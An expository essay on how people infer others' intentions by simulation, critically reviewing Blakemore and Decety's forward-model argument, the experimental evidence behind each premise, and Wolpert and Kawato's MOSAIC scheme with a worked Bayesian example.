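# Inferring Intentions by Simulation, in People and in Machines

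## Intentions, actions and two theories of how people read them

People infer each other's intentions all the time, mostly by watching what others do. Suppose a woman at a dinner table reaches for a glass. A guest sitting opposite can see the path her hand takes, its speed, and how wide her fingers open. He can also see that she is about to take hold of the glass. He may guess why she wants it, perhaps because she is thirsty or wants to clear the table. If she catches the host's eye and tilts the glass to show that it is empty, he may realise that she is asking for more wine. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists have argued since the 1980s about how he infers any of this from her movements. One answer is that he unconsciously uses himself as a model of her, and works out what he would have intended if he had moved that way.

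### What there is to infer

The kinematics of a movement are its measurable features, such as path, speed and grip width. An intention is the mental state that a purposeful action carries out, and the woman has more than one at once. Her motor intention is to close her hand round the glass, which is the act under way. Her prior intention is her reason for that act, perhaps to drink, to tidy up or to get a refill. The distinction goes back to the philosopher John Searle, who in 1983 used "intention in action" for what many later writers call a motor intention. Brincker's *If the Motor System is No Mirror* gives the example of a water fountain, where the motor intention is to turn the knob and the prior intention is to get a drink.

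Prior intentions may or may not involve other people. Becchio, Manera and colleagues (2012), in *Grasping intentions*, give the example of a person who grasps an apple to eat it (an individual intention), to offer it to someone (a social intention), or to show it to someone (a communicative intention). Communication is unusual because it works by changing what the other person thinks, so it succeeds only if that person recognises the intention, as when a guest tilts an empty glass to ask the host for a refill.

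Motor and prior intentions are kept apart because they relate differently to the visible movement. *What Are They Up To?* (Chambon, Domenech and colleagues, 2011) describes the relation as one-to-one for simple acts, so that a successful grasp implies an intention to grasp. More general goals aren't tied to a particular movement. The woman could get her drink by lifting the glass or by bending down to a straw, and she could lift the glass to drink, to make a toast or to take it to the sink. On this account, even with a perfect view of her hand, the guest needs other information to choose among these reasons, such as the knowledge that she has just eaten a very salty soup.

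The guest therefore has two tasks. Action identification means recognising what someone is doing, and intention identification means working out why. The tasks almost coincide for motor intentions, since anyone who recognises a grasp knows that the person means to grasp, but they are distinct for prior intentions. Much of the disagreement about simulation comes from confusing the two tasks, often by calling both "action understanding". Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in “action understanding”*, complains that nobody has clearly defined the phrase, and that researchers have applied it to perceiving an action, to identifying its goal and to computing the actor's intention in a particular context. Thompson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Is action understanding an automatic process?*, still used it for identifying both actions and intentions. The word "goal"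 is also ambiguous, since it can refer to reaching towards the right or to reaching for a cup in order to drink coffee. *Action Recognition Depends on Observer’s Level of Action Control* (2013) distinguishes the two senses for this reason.

The ambiguity makes evidence harder to interpret. If an experiment showed that an observer's motor system helps to tell one grip from another, that would be a finding about action identification. Tidoni and Candidi (2016), in *Understanding intentions from actions*, hold that distinguishing what someone does, and how, is fundamental to understanding why, so for them the finding would also bear on intentions. Jacob and Jeannerod (2005), in *The motor theory of social cognition*, could accept the finding without conceding anything about prior intentions, because they think simulating a movement yields only the motor intention. Becchio and colleagues dispute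 this because people shape the hand differently depending on what they mean to do next. The movement may therefore carry more information about the prior intention than Jacob and Jeannerod allow. How much more is an empirical question that a definition cannot settle.

### Theory-theory and simulation theory

Reading intentions is one part of a wider ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and it is also called mindreading or mentalising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, revised 2017) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes there are none left at home but some at the local shop. Someone who knows this can explain why Steve has gone out, predict where he is heading, and meet him there. The term "theory of mind" is a little misleading, because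 it names the ability but comes from one disputed explanation of it.

That explanation is theory-theory, the view that people understand others by applying general knowledge about how minds work. Such knowledge would typically include the rule that someone who wants a result, and believes that an act will bring it about, will decide on that act unless something interferes. A guest who knows that the woman wants water, and that she believes there is some in the glass, can infer that she will reach for it. If he sees her reach, he can look for a want and a belief that would have led to it. He may be unable to state the rule he is using, just as most speakers cannot state the grammar of their language. Stich and Nichols (1992), who defend theory-theory in *Folk Psychology*, point out that cognitive scientists explain most abilities this way, by positing a store of rules that people use unconsciously.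 Theory-theorists disagree about where the rules come from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think that children build them up roughly as scientists do, by testing hypotheses against evidence, while others think that much of the knowledge is innate.

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed the alternative, simulation theory, in 1986. Alvin Goldman became an influential defender of it from 1989 on. Heal's *Replication and Functionalism* (2003, first published 1986) describes her opponents as treating other people the way we treat stars or clouds, as complicated objects whose insides we guess at from their outward behaviour. She thought it much more plausible that we replicate other people's thinking in ourselves.

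Stich and Nichols were critics of simulation theory, but they found the early accounts of simulation sketchy and filled in the mechanism. Ordinarily, a person's beliefs and desires go into a decision-making system, which sends its decisions to the systems that control movement. Suppose people can disconnect decision-making from movement, or take it "off-line". They can then feed it pretend beliefs and desires, the ones they think another person has. The system reaches a decision as usual, but instead of acting on it, they use it to predict what the other person will do. If the two people's systems work alike and the pretend inputs are close to the real ones, the prediction will often be right, even though the predictor has used no rules about how people decide. Stich and Nichols compare this to putting a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel instead of calculating from a textbook how the real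 one will fly.

Reading an intention from an action means working back from a decision to the beliefs and desires behind it, and the mechanism just described does not run backwards. Gordon and Goldman propose a kind of trial and error instead. Stich and Nichols describe a stranger in a restaurant who comes up and starts speaking in a foreign language. He may know no other language and want to ask something, or he may hope to impress the diners or make them laugh. Each of these pairings of a desire with a belief, put into the decision-making system, produces the decision to speak that language, so each is a possible explanation. Knowledge about the stranger rules out some of them, since a dour man is probably not joking. To choose among the rest, Goldman's observer assumes that the stranger is psychologically similar and settles on the beliefs that would come naturally to the observer. Simulation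 therefore generates and checks the possible explanations, but the choice among them depends largely on background knowledge and an assumption of similarity.

Simulation theorists argue mainly from economy. People already have a decision-making system, so a separate store of knowledge about how decisions come about looks redundant. Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that simulation still depends on such knowledge. If he makes believe that he is a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on what he knows about physics, and he saw no reason why making believe that he has someone else's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people, unlike bridges, are very similar to the person simulating them, who can therefore let the process run instead of calculating its outcome. Frank Jackson renewed the objection in 1999, arguing that the simulator must at least assume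 that people are alike, which is already a piece of theory. One answer, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that simulation requires people to be alike but doesn't require the simulator to know that they are, just as salt's dissolving depends on its molecular structure and not on any knowledge of chemistry.

The answer seems right when the observer only has to run a process. It is less convincing for the restaurant example, where the observer also uses particular facts about the stranger, which any theory would count as knowledge. Many theorists now accept a mixture of simulation and theory. Heal herself restricts simulation to thinking in which one thought gives a reason for the next. For example, an observer can simulate someone's decision to call a restaurant if the observer knows that the person wants sushi and believes the restaurant takes phone orders. But to predict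 how a drug will affect that person, the observer needs information about what the drug does.

### Simulation as reuse

Stich and Nichols proposed retiring the word "simulation" in 1997, and in *Rethinking Co-cognition* they repeated their complaint that it "picks out no natural or theoretically interesting category". The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to defining a simulated mental state as one that resembles the state it stands for, because a theory could produce a good likeness too. Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana. One person pictures a yellow banana using his own visual system. Another forms an equally good image by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of how vision works. Both images resemble what Lisa sees, but the second person has done exactly what theory-theorists say people do.

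Hurley therefore defined simulation as reuse, in which a mechanism that serves one function in a person's own life is also used to represent someone else. Goldman replied that reuse alone is too broad a criterion. A man who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana is reusing the right mechanism, but he is not simulating Lisa. Some philosophers now require both reuse and resemblance. Simulating an intention means reusing the process that produces one's own actions or decisions, without acting, to represent someone else's. This definition excludes Goldman's daydreamer, who is not representing Lisa, and the prodigious reasoner, who does not reuse that process.

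People easily confuse simulation in this sense with conscious imagining, imitation and empathy. A person can simulate without noticing, and can also imagine with the help of a theory, as an engineer does when picturing an aeroplane in a wind tunnel. Imitation involves making the movement, whereas simulation stops short of it. Empathy, in ordinary speech, suggests kindness, but a chess player can simulate her opponent's thinking in order to win.

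Emotional contagion, or catching another person's feeling, is harder to separate. A 2003 brain-scanning study by Wicker and colleagues found that the left anterior insula responded both when people inhaled foul smells and when they watched disgusted faces. If watching a disgusted face makes Lisa feel some disgust, she has not yet judged that the other person is disgusted. Goldman thinks she must also recognise the feeling as disgust and attribute it to the other person. Gordon disagrees, holding that someone who has imaginatively become the other person already represents that person's state of mind without further judgement. Similarly, the guest at the dinner table would not learn much from a copy of the woman's motor plan in his brain unless something marked the plan as hers.

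### Deliberate and automatic simulation

The chess player knows what she is doing and can stop when she likes. Goldman calls this high-level simulation, which is typically conscious and voluntary and does not depend on anything in view. Low-level simulation is typically unconscious and automatic, and is triggered by something the person sees. In the usual example, seeing another person grasp a mug activates the observer's own motor system for grasping.

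Deliberate and automatic simulation would both count as reuse, but they start from different things. Deliberate simulation of a decision starts from beliefs and desires, so it deals with prior intentions from the outset. Automatic simulation of a movement starts from the sight of a moving hand, and could most plausibly recover the motor intention. Success with chess moves is therefore poor evidence that people read intentions from grasps, just as activity in the motor system is poor evidence that they work out chess moves by simulation. An account of prior intentions based on automatic simulation has to explain how an observer who sees a hand move works out that the person is thirsty.

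In 2001, the neuroscientists Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Jean Decety suggested that people may unconsciously simulate an action they see and estimate what their own intention would have been if they had performed it. They drew on research into the internal models the brain uses to control movement. A forward model predicts the sensory consequences of a motor command, such as how a glass will feel as the fingers close on it. An inverse model gives the motor command needed for a desired result, such as getting the hand to the glass. They also drew on work on mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees the action performed. Researchers in Parma discovered these cells in macaque monkeys, and in 1998 Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese were the first to connect them with simulation theory. Researchers still disagree about what the cells contribute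 to mind reading.

This leaves open whether people identify intentions by simulating the actions they see or in some other way, such as by asking which goal would make the action sensible. It also leaves open whether an artificial agent could read others by modelling itself, even when the others are human. Heal and Goldman's reply to Dennett relied on the simulator being like the person simulated, as two dinner guests are in the relevant ways, and a machine may not be enough like a human guest for the reply to apply.

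## Blakemore and Decety's argument, premise by premise

Blakemore and Decety (2001), in *From the perception of action to the understanding of intention*, a seven-page review in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, dealt with what they regarded as a low level of theory of mind: the ability to understand what people intend by watching what they do. They thought this ability might be a prerequisite for understanding beliefs and desires. They drew on existing experiments, several of them their own, and did not run a new one to test their proposal. They did not number their steps either, but the argument has five premises:

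1. The brain treats biological motion, meaning the movement of people and other animals, as a special category.
2. People automatically attribute intentions to such movement.
3. People recognise their own actions because a forward model predicts the sensory consequences.
4. The same stored predictions could work in reverse, leading from the observed consequences of an action to the intention that would have produced them.
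5. Motor areas of the brain are active when people watch actions.

Blakemore and Decety first claim that people pick out living movement and see intentions in it. They then propose that people infer others' intentions with the same mechanism they use to monitor their own movements. The activity in motor areas is meant to show that the brain does something like this when a person watches others.

### Premise 1: biological motion is special

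In the early 1970s the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson fixed lights to actors' main joints and recorded them moving in the dark, so viewers saw only about a dozen bright dots. Even without knowing what the dots were, people quickly and easily recognised a person walking. Other researchers found that viewers can tell a walker's sex from the dots and recognise emotions and complex actions such as dancing. Three-month-old babies can distinguish a walker made of dots from the same dots moving at random. Blakemore and Decety took this as a sign that the ability may become hard-wired early in life, although three-month-olds may also have learned it by watching people move.

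Brain imaging linked the perception of human movement to the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the side of the brain. In one study, part of it responded more to dots that formed a moving person than to dots that all drifted in the same direction at the same speed, especially in the right hemisphere. *Does Perception of Biological Motion Rely on Specific Brain Regions?* (Grèzes, Fonlupt and colleagues, 2001), with Decety as senior author, used a stricter comparison, between dots that formed a moving person and dots that formed a rotating solid object. The person produced activity in the rear part of the superior temporal sulcus, again mostly on the right, and in the left parietal cortex, while the object produced activity further back in the brain.

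These findings are good evidence that people and their brains respond differently to living movement, but it is less clear what the brain is responding to. Michels, Lappe and Vaina (2005), in *Visual areas involved in the perception of human movement from dynamic form*, started from earlier evidence that people can see a walker in displays with no local motion, so the changing shape of the body must contribute. According to *A region of right posterior superior temporal sulcus responds to observed intentional actions* (2004), one region in the same part of the brain responds to how body motion relates to the surroundings rather than to the motion as such, as one might expect of a region that deals with purposes.

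Even on the most favourable reading, this premise concerns only action identification. A viewer who recognises a walker in a cloud of dots does not yet know where the walker is going or why. Ramsey and Hamilton (2010) similarly point out that seeing that something is alive does not by itself reveal its goal.

### Premise 2: people see intentions in movement

Most of the evidence for this premise comes from displays that contain no bodies. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel showed the film to 34 female undergraduates and asked them to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though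 she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a woman, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people, so their answers show which intentions viewers see, but not whether viewers see intentions without being prompted. All but one used words such as "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 33 thought the disc had gone into the house to hide or to get away from the fight. Heider and Simmel attributed this agreement to the timing and arrangement of events. The disc goes in just as the two triangles are hitting each other, and a viewer who saw only the disc's path would have had much less reason to think it was hiding.

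Blakemore and Decety write that Heider and Simmel's viewers "could not resist" attributing intentions, and they call the process automatic. The experiment shows that nearly everyone saw the shapes as living agents without prompting. It does not show that they could not resist, because nobody asked them to try. If attribution were automatic, it would happen even when people were trying to do something else, such as measuring the angles of the triangles.

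Castelli and colleagues (2000), in *Movement and Mind*, looked for the brain activity behind such judgements. They used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to scan six healthy adults watching silent animations of geometrical shapes. Some animations led viewers to attribute mental states to the shapes, and others led them only to describe simple actions. The first kind produced more activity in four main regions: the medial prefrontal cortex, the area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, the underside and tip of the temporal lobe, and part of the visual cortex. Blakemore and Decety also single out the medial prefrontal cortex in studies where people have to work out what a character in a story or cartoon believes.

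None of the four is a motor area, which is some evidence against a theory based on simulating movements. But the scans show only the difference between two kinds of animation, so if viewers simulated the movements in both, the motor activity would have cancelled out. With only six participants, the study could also easily have missed smaller effects. Castelli and colleagues note that earlier studies had linked the same regions to self-monitoring, which fits a simulation theory.

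A bigger difficulty is that an observer who sees a hand close round a glass has made that movement thousands of times, but nobody has a stored motor command for gliding across a screen as a triangle. Viewers might first decide that the triangle is chasing the disc, and then imagine why they would chase someone. They would then be simulating a decision rather than a movement, and only after identifying the chase. So the best evidence that people read intentions into movement comes from a case that the mechanism in the next two premises does not obviously cover.

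### Premise 3: a forward model identifies one's own actions

When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it is thought to send a copy, called an efference copy, to the forward model, which uses it to predict what the movement will feel like. The brain then compares the prediction with the sensations that arrive. If they match, the brain treats the sensations as self-produced and weakens them. A touch from outside comes with no efference copy, so the forward model cannot predict it accurately and the person feels it at full strength. This would explain why people find it hard to tickle themselves.

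Blakemore and the neuroscientists Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert had tested this in several experiments. In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli* (1999), they asked people to move one robot's arm with the left hand, while a second robot turned the movement into a touch on the right palm. In other trials, a robot produced the touch without them. People consistently rated the touch they had produced themselves as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant. For *Central cancellation of self-produced tickle sensation* (1998), they scanned people's brains while either the person's own right hand or an experimenter moved a device that stroked the left palm. The part of the cortex that handles touch responded less when people moved the device themselves.

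A further experiment varied how well the prediction matched the touch. In *The cerebellum is involved in predicting the sensory consequences of action* (2001), Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert again had people move one robot so that another touched the opposite palm, but a computer delayed the touch by up to 300 milliseconds. The longer the delay, the more active the right side of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The participants did not notice the delays, so the brain seems to compare the prediction with the touch unconsciously. This matters because Blakemore and Decety claim that observers simulate unconsciously. According to *Why can't you tickle yourself?* (2000), the dampening also weakens as the touch differs more from the prediction.

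Of the five premises, this one has the most direct experimental support. The forward model is still an inference from such results, and *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* (2019) still introduced it as a theory. As its title indicates, people can quickly learn and unlearn to expect a delay between moving and feeling the touch. This fits Blakemore and Decety's view that the predictions come from experience.

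But the experiments are about recognising that one caused a touch, not recognising what one intended. The woman at the dinner table does not work out from the feel of the glass that she meant to pick it up. Her brain already had the command, and the forward model only predicted what would follow. The mechanism also depends on the efference copy, which the guest watching her does not have.

### Premise 4: the predictions could work in reverse

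The forward model normally predicts the consequences of a motor command. To extend their account from self-monitoring to how people read each other, Blakemore and Decety suggest that when a person watches someone else, "a related mechanism could operate in the reverse direction". The observer would first match what he sees to the stored predictions of what his own actions look and feel like. From those he would estimate the motor commands, and then the intentions, that normally come before such an action. He would make these estimates by unconsciously simulating the same action in the same context.

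Blakemore and Decety give the example of a thirsty person who reaches for a glass of water, intending to pick it up and drink. Over years of picking up glasses, the person's forward model has stored the sensory information that goes with this intention, including the weight of the glass, the movement of the arm and the force of the grip. When the same person sees someone else pick up a glass, the brain may retrieve these stored predictions and use them to estimate what its own commands and intentions would have been. In this way, they write, the observer could infer from a woman's reach that she means to pick up the glass, lift it to her mouth and quench her thirst.

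Blakemore and Decety offer no experiment that asked participants to infer an intention and checked whether they used a forward model to do it. The touch experiments show that people predict the consequences of their own commands, and the scans show activity in people who are watching others. A direct test would have to change the forward model, for example by teaching people a new relation between their movements and the results, and then check whether they attributed different intentions to others. Blakemore and Decety accordingly word their claims tentatively, writing that the mechanism "could" operate in reverse, that the stored predictions "may" come into play, and that it "might" be possible to estimate another person's internal states in this way.

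Blakemore and Decety also move quickly from commands to intentions when they write that the observer could estimate the "motor commands (and therefore the intentions)" behind an action. The observer could estimate the motor intention to grasp the glass this way, but not the thirst, since the same movement could serve other prior intentions. The inference to thirst therefore has to rest on the assumption of the same context. If the guest takes account of the salty soup and the full glass, he may well find that he would have been thirsty in her place, but then he has learned about her thirst largely from the soup. Blakemore and Decety do not explain how the context gets into the simulation.

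There is also a mismatch between the senses. Two of the three kinds of stored information in the example, the weight of the glass and the force of the grip, are things that a person feels, and the guest feels neither. He can only watch the movement, from an angle at which he never sees his own arm. The mechanism therefore needs to translate a view of another person's body into the terms of his own, and the tickling experiments, which concern touch, do not show how this could be done. Later researchers have turned the reversal into working models. In *Sensorimotor Coarticulation in the Execution and Recognition of Intentional Actions*, a simulated observer tries out several actions and favours the one that best predicts what it sees, but that model is built on the assumption that actor and observer share the same basic movements.

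### Premise 5: motor areas are active when people watch

If observers simulate actions, the parts of the brain that produce actions should also be active when people watch them. By 2001 there was a good deal of evidence that they are. In monkeys, the evidence came from individual cells called mirror neurons. In humans, researchers using several kinds of brain scan and magnetic stimulation had found that the premotor cortex, the posterior parietal cortex and the cerebellum are active both when people act and when they watch others act. One study found that watching movements of the mouth, hand and foot activates the same parts of the premotor cortex as making those movements.

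The most telling result comes from *New aspects of motion perception* (Stevens et al., 2000), which Decety co-authored. The study used a visual illusion in which two still pictures of a person alternate, with one arm in a different position in each. When the gap between the pictures is 150 to 350 milliseconds, viewers see the arm pass straight through the person's knee. When it is 550 to 750 milliseconds, they see the arm go round the knee. Moving objects don't produce this change. *Paths of Apparent Human Motion Follow Motor Constraints* reports that objects seem to take the shortest path, whereas a human body appears to take a longer path that it could follow in reality.

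Stevens and colleagues scanned people with PET while they watched such pictures. An area of the visual cortex that processes motion responded to both paths, but the premotor cortex, a neighbouring motor area and parts of the parietal cortex responded only when the arm went round the knee. The motor system thus appears to respond to human movements only when the viewer could make them, as one would expect if it were simulating them. However, the possible and impossible movements also differed in speed, because people see the possible path only with the longer gap. The comparison with objects helps to show that human movement matters, but the difference in timing makes the result slightly harder to interpret.

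An arm going round a knee also has no obvious purpose, and the viewers did not have to find one. At most, the study shows that motor areas help people see what a body is doing. The same limitation applies to the studies in which people watched actions in order to imitate them later. These found activity in premotor and parietal areas and the cerebellum, but people who know they will have to copy a movement may just be preparing to make it.

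So this premise accurately describes what the brain does, and it is compatible with the reversed forward model. But it doesn't show that observers need the motor activity to understand an action, since the activity could just as well result from understanding it. It also doesn't settle which parts of the brain deal with intentions. According to *Recruitment of Both the Mirror and the Mentalizing Networks When Observing Social Interactions Depicted by Point-Lights*, people who watch dot figures interacting use both motor areas and the regions associated with attributing mental states, and the contribution of the motor areas remains controversial.

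### Infants who complete a failed action

Blakemore and Decety also appeal to imitation, which they regard as overt simulation. If babies can copy other people's movements almost from birth, they must have some early link between seeing an action and making it, and that link might help them learn what other people intend. Much of this argument depends on reports that newborns imitate facial expressions, and Powell and Spelke (2017) note that the interpretation of those reports is controversial.

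The main evidence on intentions comes from older infants. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five specially made objects, including a dumbbell that came apart, a string of beads with a cylinder to put it in, and a loop that fitted over a prong. One group of ten saw an adult complete the action with each object. A second group saw him try three times and fail, for example because his hand slipped off the dumbbell or the beads fell outside the cylinder. A third group saw him handle the objects for the same length of time without trying to do anything, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each infant then had 20 seconds with each object.

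The infants who had seen only failures completed the action in 80% of trials, about as often as those who had seen it done properly (76%) and far more often than the two control groups (20% and 24%). Meltzoff then showed the dumbbell to 60 more infants. Half saw a person's hands slip off it, and half saw a mechanical device with pincers make the same movements. In the first group, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the machine, though both groups had watched with almost complete attention.

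Meltzoff concluded that the infants saw people, but not machines, in terms of goals and intentions. He was careful about how much this meant. They might have understood what the action was for without thinking of any mental state in the adult, and he doubted that they considered prior intentions at all. (The adult was in fact only pretending to try, so the intention that the infants seemed to detect was not there.)

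Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, thought the infants might have been learning about the objects and not about the adult. An adult who repeatedly drops beads on the rim of a cylinder shows that beads and cylinder go together, whatever he intends. They repeated the experiment with forty 19-month-olds and added a group who saw each object before and after the action, with a screen hiding the action itself. Those infants completed 48% of the actions, compared with 54% in the group that saw failed attempts. In a second experiment, with forty infants of about 17 months, an adult held the relevant parts close together for ten seconds and then put them back. Infants who saw this completed 48% of the actions, and those who saw failed attempts completed 44%.

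Huang and colleagues also found that infants who had seen the full action usually began by copying it, while those who had seen a failed attempt more often began with something else. If the second group had understood at once what the adult was trying to do, they would probably have done it first. But the study had only ten infants in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference between seeing a failed attempt and seeing the parts together. It also doesn't explain why so few infants copied Meltzoff's machine, which had shown them the same pulling and slipping. However, Meltzoff tested the machine with only one object, and infants may be readier to learn from people.

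If Meltzoff was right that the infants worked out the goal, that would support the idea that people understand goals early, but it would not show that they do so by simulation. The infants did not copy the movement they had seen, and they could have worked out what to do instead from general knowledge about people just as well as by asking what they would have wanted themselves. The proposal that imitation helps infants interpret others, which Blakemore and Decety cite, comes from a book that Meltzoff wrote with the theory-theorist Alison Gopnik.

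### What Blakemore and Decety left open

In their conclusion, Blakemore and Decety describe the brain as "a powerful simulating machine", a bolder claim than any in their account of the reversed forward model. They then list questions for future experiments, including how far, and at what level, people represent their own intentions and those of others in the same way, and how observing an action allows people to read an intention. They had proposed the reversed forward model to answer the second question, so they evidently did not think they had settled it.

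Blakemore and Decety also ask how to distinguish between the information observers get from a movement and the prior knowledge they bring to it. Ten years later, Chambon and colleagues studied this question and found that the two interact in a way that depends on the type of intention. They suggested that simulation accounts had emphasized the movement while theory-theory had emphasized prior knowledge, so the two theories might be compatible.

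The argument leaves open how the brain tells its own intentions from other people's if it uses the same representations for both. The work on self-produced touch suggests that an efference copy could distinguish them, since only the person acting has one. But an observer who simulates the action by preparing a command and then holding it back might have a copy too. Blakemore and Decety do not say what would then mark the intention as someone else's.

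## How a model of one's own movements could be run in reverse

Blakemore and Decety proposed running a forward model in reverse to infer the intention behind an action, but they did not explain how. Daniel Wolpert, who had run the tickling experiments with Blakemore, and Mitsuo Kawato had already worked out much of the mathematics while trying to explain how people handle objects of different weights. In their scheme, the brain runs several forward models at once and relies most on the one that predicts best. An observer could compare possible intentions in the same way, without running a model backwards.

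### Why a forward model has no unique inverse

A forward model takes two inputs and gives one output:

predicted sensation = f(state, command)

The state is the current condition of the body, such as the arm's position and speed, and the command is the signal to the muscles. *Multiple paired forward and inverse models for motor control* (Wolpert and Kawato, 1998) uses a version that predicts the arm's next state, but the logic is the same.

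Each combination of state and command leads to a single prediction, but different commands can have the same result. In a very simple imaginary arm, the height of the hand is just the lift from the shoulder plus the lift from the elbow. If the hand has risen 30 centimetres, the shoulder may have contributed 20 and the elbow 10, or each may have contributed 15, and nobody could tell which from the height alone. Real bodies allow far more combinations. Wolpert, Doya and Kawato (2003), in *A unifying computational framework for motor control and social interaction*, point out that people have about 600 muscles. Even if each muscle could only be contracted or relaxed, there would be 2^600 patterns, more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

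The result of a motor command also depends on things an observer may not be able to see. The same command lifts an empty glass faster than a full one, so an observer who cannot see how full the glass is cannot work out the command from the speed. Some movements, such as the gliding of Heider and Simmel's triangle, do not come from a motor command.

People do move, so the brain must have some way of choosing among the commands that would work. The inverse model makes that choice. If the guest fed the woman's movement into his own inverse model, he would get back the command he would have used himself, not necessarily the one she used. He would also still not know why she wanted the glass.

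### Trying out each intention

The way round this is to give up looking for the one intention that must have produced the movement, and to ask how probable each candidate is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

P(intention | movement, context) ∝ P(movement | intention, context) × P(intention | context)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the likelihood, the probability that someone with this intention would move like this in this context. The second is the prior, the probability of the intention before the observer sees any movement. The observer multiplies the two for each possible intention, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

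Only the likelihood requires a model of movement, and that model runs in its normal direction. The guest imagines that he wants to drink, lets his motor system produce a command for drinking, and predicts what the movement would look like. He then does the same for clearing the table. The closer a prediction is to the movement he sees, the higher the likelihood of that intention.

Bayes' rule does not require simulation. A theory-theorist could say that the guest gets the likelihood from knowing how thirsty people usually pick up a glass. The process is simulation only if he gets the likelihood from the system that moves his own hand.

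As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the guest himself grips a glass 6 cm above the table when he means to drink and 9 cm above it when he means to clear it away. The height of his grip varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm in both cases. He now sees the woman grip her glass at 7 cm. If his grip heights follow a bell curve, the likelihood of each intention is proportional to exp(−d²/(2 × 1.5²)), where d is the distance between the grip he sees and his own usual grip for that intention. For drinking, d is 1 cm and the result is 0.80. For clearing away, d is 2 cm and the result is 0.41. If he thought the two intentions equally probable beforehand, the probability that she means to drink is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.41), or about 0.66.

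Now suppose that the meal is over and people have started carrying plates to the kitchen, so that clearing away is four times as likely as drinking. The priors are 0.8 for clearing away and 0.2 for drinking, and after the guest sees the same grip, the probability of drinking is now about 0.33. He comes to the opposite conclusion because the grip favours drinking by only about two to one, which is not enough to outweigh the context. He would need to see a grip below about 6.5 cm to conclude that she was probably going to drink.

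If the guest gripped a glass at the same height for both purposes, the two likelihoods would be equal and the observer would be left with his priors. Simulating the movement helps him only to the extent that different intentions produce different movements. Experiments would have to test whether real grips differ in this way.

### Several models predicting in parallel

Wolpert and Kawato began with a problem in controlling one's own body. A person picking up a can needs a different motor command depending on whether it is full or empty, and may not know which. A single controller for all situations would have to be enormously complex, while a simpler one would have to adapt whenever the situation changed and would make large errors until it did. They proposed that the brain has many modules, each pairing a forward model with an inverse model suited to the same context. With only 32 inverse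 models, each either contributing to the command or not, the brain would have about four billion combinations.

Wolpert and colleagues call the scheme MOSAIC and illustrate it with a teapot that is either full or empty. Before the lift, cues such as the look of the teapot give each module a starting weight. The brain then sends a command to the muscles and a copy of it to both forward models. The forward model for an empty teapot predicts an early, high lift, while the one for a full teapot predicts a later, lower one. The brain compares both predictions with what the person sees and feels. If the teapot is empty, the first prediction has the smaller error, so the module for an empty teapot gains weight and its inverse model gains more control over the movement.

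The weight, which Wolpert and Kawato call the module's responsibility, is:

weight = prior × exp(−error²/σ²), divided by the total for all modules

The constant σ² sets how quickly the weight falls as the error grows. The formula applies Bayes' rule again, with the early cues giving the prior and the prediction errors the likelihood. For two modules and a σ² of 4.5 (twice the square of 1.5), it gives exactly the results of the grip example. The weights also govern learning. A module that has predicted well receives most of the correction, so over time the modules specialise in different contexts.

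A bad lift shows the brain that the active controller was unsuitable, but not which other controller to switch to. Forward models solve this problem because they can all make predictions at once, including those whose controllers are idle. This also makes the scheme attractive as an account of watching other people, since an observer's controllers are all idle.

Some evidence supports the scheme as an account of movement. People who have often worn prism goggles, which shift what they see to one side, come to adjust their reach as soon as they feel the goggles, even when the lenses are missing. This suggests that they have stored a separate way of moving and can switch to it on a cue. Wolpert and Kawato predicted that people learning a new task would be able to predict the results of their movements before they could control them. *Predict and control* (Jones, 2003) describes an experiment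 by Flanagan and colleagues that found this order, at least in some circumstances. *Multiple Paired Forward-Inverse Models for Human Motor Learning and Control* (Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato, 1998) showed in simulations that such a system can learn to handle several objects. But none of this evidence concerns watching other people.

### From one's own movements to someone else's

Five years later, Wolpert and colleagues adapted the scheme to observation. It would work as follows:

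1. The observer converts the sight of the actor into the terms that his own motor system uses, such as the angles of the joints.
2. Each of his inverse models produces the command that it would give in the actor's position, in view of the movement so far.
3. These commands go to the paired forward models instead of to his muscles, and each forward model predicts the actor's next position.
4. He compares the predictions with what the actor does next, and the modules with the smallest errors gain weight.

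This answers one difficulty with Blakemore and Decety's proposal, which is that the observer has no copy of the actor's motor command. The observer's own inverse models supply substitute commands, and the comparison with the actor's movement shows which is best.

As the actor moves, different modules gain weight in turn. If she is balancing a walking stick on her finger, the observer might register module 2, then 4, then 3. This sequence describes her movement in terms of actions he can perform, so he could imitate her by activating the same modules in the same order. In preliminary simulations, a system of this kind learned by observation to swing a jointed stick upright.

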